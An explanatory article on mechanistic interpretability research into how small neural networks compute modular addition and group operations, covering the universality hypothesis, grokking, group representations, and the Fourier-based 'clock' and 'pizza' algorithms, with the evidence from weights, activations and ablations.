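# Do neural networks learn the same algorithm for modular addition and group operations?

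## Modular addition, groups and the universality hypothesis

To compute (a + b) mod n, one adds two whole numbers, divides the sum by n and keeps the remainder. On a clock, where n is 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Since 2022, researchers have trained many small neural networks on modular addition and related tasks from group theory, then studied how the networks compute their answers. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes for a given input).

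These small networks are interesting because they can help show whether networks trained on the same task usually learn the same internal solution. Two networks can give the correct answer on every input and still compute it in different ways. If training usually produces the same solution, studying one model in detail teaches researchers about similar models. If it doesn't, they have to start again with each new model.

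### The universality hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues made a first attempt to settle the question by experiment. They trained four image-recognition networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, so that only the random starting weights differed. All four reached just under 59 per cent accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of one another. They then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it best. Many first-layer units had a near-perfect match, but the worst-matched ones had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their best partner. Groups of units often covered the same small space of patterns even where the individual units did not match.

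Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the universality hypothesis its current form in *Zoom In*, an essay on image networks. They defined a feature as a property of the input that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to, such as a curved edge, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The last of their three "speculative claims" was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that curve detectors appeared in four well-known image networks. They also explained that correlations like those of Li and colleagues could not settle whether the claim was true, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs but are different features.

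Whether the hypothesis is true mainly affects where researchers should spend their effort. Olah and colleagues wrote that if it holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for the same entries in every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

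The universality hypothesis is that different models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished two versions. Under strong universality, similarly trained models learn the same specific features and circuits. Weak universality requires only that models share underlying principles, which each may implement with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues' experiments on group operations led them to accept the weak version and reject the strong one. Later researchers disputed the algorithm on which they had based this conclusion. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, note that the hypothesis had come to look untenable and propose a new version of it.

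The weak version can be a substantial claim or a nearly empty one, depending on what counts as a "principle". A sufficiently abstract principle will fit almost any two networks that give the same answers, so the more abstract the principle, the less informative a defence of weak universality is.

### A task with a known answer

Checking whether two networks share an algorithm is easier with a task whose possible algorithms mathematicians already understand well. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, supplied a family of such tasks. They hid part of an operation table, such as a multiplication table, and trained a network to fill in the blanks. The network receives two elements a and b and must predict their product ab, where "product" means the result of whatever operation the table uses. For modular addition, the product is (a + b) mod n.

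The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about the numbers' digits or order, so it can learn the structure of the operation only from how the symbols combine. Some tasks with different names are therefore the same task. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all powers of 2 mod 5 (1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2², and 3 is the remainder when 2³ is divided by 5), so multiplying two of them mod 5 amounts to adding their exponents mod 4. Because the symbols are arbitrary, the network cannot distinguish this multiplication from addition mod 4.

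These tasks are also small enough that a researcher can run a trained network on every possible input. Addition mod 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs, and composing two rearrangements of five objects has 120 × 120 = 14,400. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, point out that such brute-force checking is infeasible in any real-world setting, where there are too many inputs to list. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, list further advantages, including a small network and a large body of existing mathematics. They report that they still found the project hard and its outcome surprising, even though the task itself was completely known.

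### The two networks

Most of the experiments use one of two architectures. The simpler has embeddings and a single hidden layer. An embedding is a lookup table that turns each symbol into a list of numbers, and this network has one table for the left input and another for the right, since order matters in many groups. In the version that Chughtai and colleagues trained, each table returns 256 numbers. A linear layer maps the resulting 512 numbers to 128 hidden neurons, and each neuron applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the 128 results into a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

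Nothing nonlinear happens between the lookup tables and the neurons, so one can multiply those matrices together in advance. The whole network then fits on one line, as Wu and colleagues write it (in slightly different notation):

$$\text{logit}(z \mid x, y) = \beta(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,l_i(x) + r_i(y)\,\big]$$

Here x and y are the inputs, z is a candidate answer and β(z) is a constant. Neuron i is described by three lists of numbers, each with one entry per element of the group. The first two lists give the contributions of the left and right inputs, and the third gives how much the neuron's output raises or lowers the score of each answer. The two inputs are combined only in the sum inside the brackets, which is the neuron's pre-activation, and the ReLU is the only nonlinear step.

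The other architecture is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind large language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one on addition mod 113. It reads three tokens, "a", "b" and "=", and turns each into 128 numbers. Four attention heads carry information from the first two positions to the third, in proportions that can depend on the inputs. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result, and the network outputs its logits at the "=" position. Attention gives this network a second place where it can multiply one input-dependent quantity by another. Chughtai and colleagues removed attention from this design to get their simpler network, because attention did not seem necessary for the task.

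Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the table and Chughtai and colleagues on 40 per cent; both tested on the rest. Both also used weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero and so penalises solutions that need large weights.

### Grokking

Networks trained in this way tend to memorise first and generalise much later. Power and colleagues first reported this pattern and named it grokking. In their most dramatic example, division mod 97 with half the table for training, the network fitted the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 optimisation steps. It barely improved on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and approached perfect accuracy there only near 1,000,000. Networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. For rearrangements of five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one more percentage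 point increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Nanda and colleagues later tracked the inside of their transformer during grokking and found that gradual internal changes precede the sudden improvement. They divide training into memorisation; circuit formation, in which a general mechanism grows while test accuracy hardly moves; and cleanup, in which weight decay removes the memorised answers and test accuracy jumps. Their networks did not grok without some form of regularisation such as weight decay. That cannot be a general requirement, because the division run above used no weight decay. However, Power and colleagues also found that adding weight decay more than halved the data a network needed compared with most other adjustments they tried.

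Grokking also occurs outside group tasks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, neither of which is a neural network. Grokking is useful for studying universality because a network that has only memorised its training examples contains no general algorithm, and the jump in test accuracy marks the point after which it is worth looking for one.

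### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. When several elements are combined in order, how they are bracketed doesn't affect the result.

The hours on a 12-hour dial form a group under addition, with 12 acting as 0. The inverse of 5 is 7, because moving the hour hand forward five hours and then seven more returns it to where it started. This is the cyclic group with 12 elements, and addition mod n is the operation of the cyclic group with n elements. The order of the two inputs does not matter in these groups.

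In a permutation group, the order of multiplication usually matters. Three cards laid in a row as ABC can be put in six orders, and each order can stand for the rearrangement that produces it from ABC. BAC swaps the first two places, ACB the last two and CBA the outer two. CAB moves every card one place to the right, with the last card moving to the front. BCA moves every card one place to the left, with the first card moving to the end, and ABC leaves the cards alone. The product ab means "carry out b, then a". Carrying out ACB and then BAC gives CAB, but carrying out BAC and then ACB gives BCA. These six rearrangements form the group S₃. The experiments mostly use S₅ and S₆, the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects, which have 120 and 720 elements.

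A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. On the dial, {0, 3, 6, 9} is a subgroup because adding any two members gives a member of the set. Adding 1 to every member gives {1, 4, 7, 10}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5, 8, 11}. These three sets are the cosets of the subgroup. They are the same size and together cover the dial without overlap. Each coset contains the hours that leave a particular remainder when divided by 3, and the cosets of a and b determine the coset of a + b. A coset therefore gives partial information about an answer, and several cosets can together determine it. For example, 11 is the only hour that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, as the Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees. On a dial with 113 hours, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group because 113 is prime, so there are no useful cosets.

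A subgroup of the card orderings has left and right cosets, formed by multiplying each of its elements by a fixed element g on the left or on the right. For example, the subgroup H = {ABC, BAC} leaves the third place unchanged. With g = CBA, the left coset gH is {CBA, CAB} and the right coset Hg is {CBA, BCA}. The left cosets of H sort the six orderings by where card C is, and the right cosets sort them by which card is in the third place.

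For H, the cosets of a and b no longer determine the coset of ab. Suppose that b puts C in the first place and a belongs to H. C ends up second if a swaps the first two places, and first if a does nothing. The cosets of a and b do determine the coset of ab when the subgroup is normal, meaning that its left and right cosets coincide. The orderings ABC, CAB and BCA form a normal subgroup, whose two cosets are the even and the odd rearrangements. Different sequences of swaps can produce the same rearrangement, but their lengths are either all even or all odd, and even and odd combine as they do when adding whole numbers. In S₅ and S₆, the only normal subgroups are the even rearrangements, the identity on its own and the full group.

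A subgroup that is not normal has other subgroups conjugate to it. Undoing g, applying an element of H and then applying g again gives an element of the conjugate subgroup gHg⁻¹. With g = CBA, this turns H into {ABC, ACB}, which leaves the first place alone instead of the third. Conjugate subgroups have the same structure in different positions, and they share cosets. For example, {CBA, CAB}, the orderings with C in first place, is a left coset of H and a right coset of its conjugate. Stander and colleagues' account of permutation networks depends on this overlap.

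### Group representations, irreps and characters

A group representation turns group elements into numbers that a neural network can multiply and add. It assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to applying the group operation: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

For the dial, one can give each hour x the matrix that rotates the plane by x twelfths of a full turn:

$$\rho_k(x) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos(2\pi kx/12) & -\sin(2\pi kx/12) \\ \sin(2\pi kx/12) & \cos(2\pi kx/12) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = 1$$

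Three hours become a rotation by 90 degrees and four hours a rotation by 120 degrees, which together make 210 degrees, or seven hours. Each hour can also turn the hand by k times 30 degrees for other whole numbers k, where k is called the frequency. At k = 5, each hour turns the hand by 150 degrees, and the twelve hours still land on twelve different points, but in a different order around the circle. At k = 3, each hour turns it by 90 degrees, so 0, 4 and 8 o'clock all have the same matrix, and the group representation separates the hours only by their remainder on division by 4. A group representation is faithful if it gives every element its own matrix. When n is prime, every frequency from 1 to n − 1 gives a faithful representation, but k and n − k are mirror images, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies for addition mod 113.

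For the cards, the obvious choice is the 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates. The one for BAC exchanges the first two:

$$\rho(\mathrm{BAC}) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All six matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, because shuffling three equal numbers changes nothing. That direction forms a group representation of its own, the trivial one, which assigns the number 1 to every element. The remaining two-dimensional piece can be pictured as an equilateral triangle with the three places at its corners. Swaps reflect the triangle, and CAB and BCA rotate it by 120 degrees. No line through the centre stays in place under all six matrices, so this piece does not split further.

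An irreducible group representation, or irrep, is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. Every finite group has a finite list of irreps, and each of its group representations is a combination of them. For addition mod n, the irreps are the trivial irrep and the frequencies. If n is even, the frequency n/2 is only one-dimensional and alternates between +1 and −1. S₃ has a trivial irrep, a sign irrep that sends even rearrangements to +1 and odd ones to −1, and the two-dimensional irrep just described, which is called "standard".

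The character of a group representation is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. It reduces each matrix to a single number:

| Irrep of S₃ | Matrix size | ABC | BAC, ACB, CBA | CAB, BCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 × 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

In every row the identity, ABC, has the largest value, and this holds for all finite groups. Repeating any element often enough gives the identity, so the eigenvalues of its matrix are complex numbers of length 1. For a d × d matrix, their sum, which is the character, can reach d only if they all equal 1, and then the matrix is the identity matrix. The character of a faithful representation therefore reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it can be used to test whether an element is the identity. On the dial, the character at frequency k is 2cos(2πkx/12),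 which is 2 at x = 0 and, for k = 1, falls to −2 at 6 o'clock.

### The Fourier transform as a change of basis

Consider any list of twelve numbers, one for each hour of the dial. One can describe it hour by hour, or as a sum of waves of different frequencies around the circle. The discrete Fourier transform converts the first description into the second:

$$\hat f(k) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} f(t)\, e^{-2\pi i k t/n}$$

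Each f̂(k) measures how much of frequency k the list contains. An inverse formula recovers the original numbers exactly. In linear-algebra terms, the transform is a change of basis, from one direction per hour to one direction per wave.

It becomes useful when a list that looks complicated in one basis is simple in the other. Take the list with 1 at 0, 4 and 8 o'clock and 0 everywhere else. In terms of waves it is

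$$f(x) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi \cdot 3x/12) + \tfrac14\cos(2\pi \cdot 6x/12)$$

with nothing at frequencies 1, 2, 4 or 5. The same list marks out a coset and consists of a few frequencies. If a researcher found it among a network's weights, both descriptions would be true, and neither alone would show which of them matters to the network's algorithm.

Any finite group has a version of the transform, with irreps in place of frequencies:

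$$\hat f(\rho) = \sum_{g} f(g)\,\rho(g)$$

The result for each irrep is a matrix instead of a single number, but the total number of matrix entries still equals the number of group elements. For S₃, the three irreps give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 entries, one for each element. S₅ has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the squares of these dimensions add up to 120, the number of elements in S₅.

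Researchers apply the transform to the lists l, r and u that make up each neuron. The parts that belong to different irreps are orthogonal, so researchers can measure each irrep's share of a neuron's weights without double counting. Chughtai and colleagues note that in an untrained network, an irrep of dimension d accounts for about d² divided by the number of group elements, which is 13 per cent for a four-dimensional irrep of S₅. A share far above this baseline is a result of training.

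Power and colleagues saw signs of such structure before anyone had proposed an algorithm to explain it. They plotted the output weights of their trained networks in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. For modular addition, the points formed a ring that could be traced by repeatedly adding 8. For S₅, they formed clusters, each of which was a coset of a ten-element subgroup or of one of its conjugates.

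## The Fourier multiplication account of modular addition

We would expect to see a ring if a network stored each number as a point on a circle. Nanda and colleagues found several such circles in the transformer they trained on addition mod 113, and worked out how the network uses them to add, a procedure they called the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) renamed it the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

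### From angles to logits

The algorithm first turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for frequency k, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The network doesn't have to calculate them, since the embedding table can hold any function of a.

Next, the network has to add two angles when it has only their cosines and sines. Rotating by wb and then by wa is the same as rotating by w(a + b), so multiplying the two rotation matrices gives the matrix for the sum. The first column of the product contains the addition formulas:

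$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Every term on the right multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. These products are the only nonlinear part of the algorithm. The algorithm needs no separate step to reduce the sum mod 113, because adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by k full turns, which leaves the cosine and sine unchanged.

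Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c. The same formula, with the angle for c subtracted, gives

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input, so they can be fixed weights in the output matrix, and the score is a weighted sum of the two numbers from the previous step. It reaches its maximum of 1 when w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens only at the correct answer. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results:

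$$\text{logit}(c \mid a, b) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where each α is a positive number that sets how much its frequency counts.

### Why the network uses several frequencies

At frequency 1, each hour on the 12-hour dial is 30 degrees. In the sum 10 + 3, the 10 becomes 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and the 3 becomes 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The addition formulas give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. The score for the answer 1 is 0.866 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The score for 2, whose angle is 60 degrees, is 0.866 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.866 = 0.866.

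The right answer wins, but only narrowly. Adding a second frequency widens the gap:

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

At frequency 5, neighbouring hours are 150 degrees apart, so the wrong answers that score nearly as high as the correct one at frequency 1 score badly. Adding the scores from both frequencies increases the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 0.13 to 1.

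With 113 numbers on the circle, some wrong answers score much closer to the correct one. As Nanda and colleagues point out, at frequency 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn. Frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores well at both frequencies, so a third frequency, 52, is needed to lower its score. A network could also separate the answers by multiplying all its logits by a large constant, but that requires large weights, which weight decay penalises.

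### Where the multiplication happens

Nanda and colleagues assign the products to the attention heads and the ReLU layer together. At the "=" position, each head outputs a weighted average of something it computes from a and something it computes from b. With fixed weights, this would only be a sum. In the trained network, however, the weights depend on the inputs. The weight A that a head gives to a is close to

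$$A = \tfrac12 + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb) + \beta(\sin wa - \sin wb)$$

for one frequency per head, and the formula fits each head with 98 to 99 per cent accuracy (as a share of variance).

To see how this produces a product, suppose that β is zero and that the head carries the sine of each input. Its output is then

$$A\sin wa + (1-A)\sin wb = \tfrac12(\sin wa + \sin wb) + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb)(\sin wa - \sin wb)$$

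Multiplying out the last term gives −α sin(w(a + b)), plus terms that each depend on only one input. The head has therefore computed one of the two quantities the algorithm needs.

Only two of the four heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have nearly opposite attention patterns, so their input-dependent parts cancel and their combined output is a plain sum of the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that these heads make up for weight decay, which keeps the embeddings small. The network also uses frequencies 14, 41 and 42, and on this account the products at those frequencies must come from the ReLU layer.

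### Evidence from weights and activations

Only six of the 56 frequencies had a sizeable component in the Fourier transform of the embedding table, whereas arbitrary codes for the 113 numbers would have been spread over all 56. The later parts of the network used five of the six, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and Lieberum could not explain the sixth, 31, in an earlier write-up of the project, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022).

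The output weights have the same structure. The matrix that takes the 512 neurons to the 113 logits is almost entirely made of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with a remainder below 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Each direction reads a particular weighted sum of the neurons, so Nanda and colleagues could check what the neurons supply there. The sum that feeds the cosine at frequency 14 is roughly

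$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb) \approx 44.1\cos(w(a+b))$$

The two coefficients are almost equal in size and opposite in sign, as the addition formula requires. A single cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in each of the ten directions.

Five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) also explained 95 per cent of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million logits over all inputs. This form does not by itself show that the network uses the algorithm, because a network using another method could have it too. If the score for c depends only on how far c is from a + b, a Fourier transform can always write the logits as a sum of such cosines. Stronger evidence is that so few frequencies suffice, and that the neurons already contain cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) before the output matrix compares them with c.

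For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial of degree at most two in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance. These neurons can be grouped by frequency, and each group's output weights contain only that group's frequency.

### Ablations in Fourier space

Nanda and colleagues then tested the account with ablations, removing or replacing parts of the network's computation and measuring the effect on its loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over inputs. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

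| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

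Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. In three of the ablations the loss fell, which suggests that the removed parts were noise. These gains are small in absolute terms because the network's accuracy was already perfect, so it could only assign more probability to the correct answers. The last row matters more because the network does worse than guessing without the ten directions, so nothing else in it can solve the task.

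These tests establish what the neurons pass on to the output, but not how the neurons compute it, because a polynomial fitted to a neuron's values would be equally accurate however those values arose.

### Progress measures and the phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could apply the same ablations throughout training, and they defined two measures for this. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, so it tracks how well the general algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies from the logits. Memorised answers follow no particular wave and should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should barely affect them. Excluded loss therefore tracks how well the network could do by memory.

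The two measures divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During memorisation, over the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its examples without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, up to epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. During cleanup, up to epoch 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the embedding and output matrices became much sparser in the Fourier basis.

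Both measures changed fairly smoothly before test loss dropped, which is evidence against the idea that training moves at random among solutions that fit the training examples until it reaches one that generalises. However, computing these measures requires knowing the final key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues note that one could instead compute excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value, which gave broadly similar curves. Neither version predicts when test loss will drop.

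### Other seeds and architectures

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed from the main one only in their random seed. Each used three or four key frequencies. Removing these frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400 but formed their circuits at different times.

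No frequency appeared in more than two of the five networks. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant mod 113 preserves the addition table but exchanges one frequency for another. When the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, nothing in the task distinguishes the frequencies, so different seeds should not be expected to produce the same ones. The variation in frequencies is therefore limited evidence against strong universality. However, this symmetry does not explain why some networks used three frequencies and others five.

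Nanda and colleagues also examined 27 networks with other training setups: more training data, two layers instead of one, the moduli 53 and 109, or dropout (switching off random neurons during training) in place of weight decay. They concluded that every network that generalised under weight decay used some variation of the algorithm. The fit varied a good deal. Cosines at the key frequencies explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 70 per cent of the table, but only 64 per cent for one trained on 80 per cent, which had just two key frequencies. With dropout, the networks used five to nine frequencies and their embeddings were not at all sparse in the Fourier basis. They suggest that these networks may have needed longer training, and that dropout encourages redundancy.

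Chughtai and colleagues reproduced the main findings for addition mod 113 in four transformers and four networks without attention. In the networks without attention, the key frequencies accounted for at least 98 per cent of the embedding and output weights, and removing the waves in a + b raised the average loss to 5.95. This time, keeping only those waves also raised the average loss, from 0.000016 to 0.0069. That is still far better than guessing, but it suggests that what was removed is not always just noise.

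The account also extends to multiplication mod a prime, which amounts to adding exponents. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on this task used all frequencies, and took this as a sign of a different, less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that result to the choice of transform. With the Fourier transform for the multiplicative group, the embedding becomes sparse and the neurons again group by frequency. A network can therefore seem to lack a simple algorithm because researchers analysed it in the wrong basis.

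### How a ReLU layer can multiply

A neuron receives a sum of contributions from a and b. If it squared its input, products would appear automatically, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², and Andrey Gromov has constructed an exact solution to modular addition with neurons of this kind. A ReLU does something similar, though less cleanly. If x and y can each be only +1 or −1, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y + \tfrac12 xy$$

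Both sides are 2 when x and y are both +1, and 0 in the other three cases. Sines and cosines also take values in between, so for them such formulas are only approximate. Nanda and Lieberum give this example:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 + \cos wa + \cos wb) \approx 0.71 + 0.695(\cos wa + \cos wb) + 0.43\cos wa\cos wb$$

Nanda had thought of attention as the obvious place for multiplication and found the use of ReLUs very surprising.

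A single neuron produces the products in the wrong proportions and mixes them with other terms. The first neuron in the main network, which has frequency 42, is approximately

$$109 - 39(\cos wa + \cos wb) - 76(\sin wa + \sin wb) + 36\sin(w(a+b)) - 10\cos wa\cos wb + 38\sin wa\sin wb$$

For a pure cos(w(a + b)), the last two coefficients would have to be equal and opposite. The unwanted terms cancel only when the output weights combine the whole group of neurons. Nanda and Lieberum observed this cancellation but called the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted" and did not explain why the neurons' errors should cancel so well. In a later review of the work, Nanda acknowledged that some details of the model remained unexplained, although the paper's abstract describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. McCracken and colleagues, who later found that first-layer neurons take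 in sums of waves, not products, also list this step among what the earlier work left unexplained.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, argue that Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the ReLU layer but treated the layer itself as a black box. They found an explanation for transformers whose attention always gives a and b equal weight. In these networks, each neuron in a frequency group responds to a wave in (a + b)/2, shifted by an angle φ of its own, and its output weights form a wave in c shifted by 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

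$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b) + \varphi)\big]\cos(wc + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, and the unwanted terms average out over the full circle. In the main network, trained on addition mod 59, the sum over neurons was within 3 to 5 per cent of the integral. In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequency groups.

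The attention in these transformers is fixed, so the result does not directly explain the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where two attention heads do some of the multiplying. Researchers disagree about how much those heads matter. Chughtai and colleagues describe attention as empirically irrelevant in that network, and their own networks produced waves in a + b without attention. Zhong and colleagues consider multiplication by attention crucial to the clock algorithm, and argue that networks without this multiplication add in a different way.

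## The pizza algorithm and how it differs from the clock

To see how a network adds without that multiplication, Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition mod 59, each on 80 per cent of the table. One had ordinary attention, like Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The other had every attention weight set to 1, so its heads could only add what they received from a and b. Both networks solved the task and stored the numbers on circles, but the logits of the constant-attention network did not follow the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues inferred that it used a different algorithm, which they named the pizza because it depends on which slice of a disc a point falls in.

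### Averaging two points on a circle

The clock algorithm multiplies sines and cosines to turn the two input points into a third point on the circle. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two input points, which usually lies inside the circle. A network can do this by adding the embeddings, without multiplying them together.

On the 12-hour dial at frequency 1, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint is at (0.25, 0.067), which is in the direction of 15 degrees, half the 30-degree angle of the correct answer, one o'clock. The midpoints of 12 and 1 and of 11 and 2 lie in the same direction but further from the centre. The midpoints of 9 and 4, 8 and 5, and 7 and 6 lie in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. All six pairs add up to one o'clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre.

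The midpoints of pairs that add up to two o'clock lie on a different line, 15 degrees further round. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. Zhong and colleagues draw this as a disc divided into 2n slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

### From the midpoint to the logits

For any a and b, the sum-to-product formulas of trigonometry give the midpoint's coordinates:

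$$x = \tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$
$$y = \tfrac12(\sin wa + \sin wb) = \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\sin\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Its angle is w(a + b)/2, plus 180 degrees if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative. The network has to double this angle to get the angle of the answer, w(a + b). Doubling also makes opposite slices equivalent, because the 180 degrees between them becomes a full turn.

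The network can double the angle with absolute values. Writing t for w(a + b)/2,

$$|x| - |y| = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\,\big(|\cos t| - |\sin t|\big) \approx \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos 2t$$

The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t works because cos 2t equals cos²t − sin²t, which factors into (|cos t| − |sin t|)(|cos t| + |sin t|). The second factor lies between 1 and √2, so leaving it out changes the result only moderately. The two sides are equal when t is a multiple of 45 degrees, and they never differ by more than 0.17. A ReLU layer can compute an absolute value with two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

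This gives the cosine of w(a + b), multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine:

$$\frac{|x+y|}{\sqrt2} - \frac{|x-y|}{\sqrt2} \approx \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\sin 2t$$

The output matrix then compares this angle with that of each candidate answer, as in the clock algorithm:

$$\text{logit}(c \mid a,b) \approx \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

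The clock formula has only the second factor. The first is the same for every candidate answer c, so at a single frequency it changes how far ahead the correct answer is but not which answer scores highest.

Zhong and colleagues prove that this factor is not specific to the circuit above. Any weighted sum of the sines and cosines of wa and wb that is symmetric in a and b equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times some function of a + b. They therefore define the pizza algorithm by this factor in the logits rather than by an exact arrangement of neurons.

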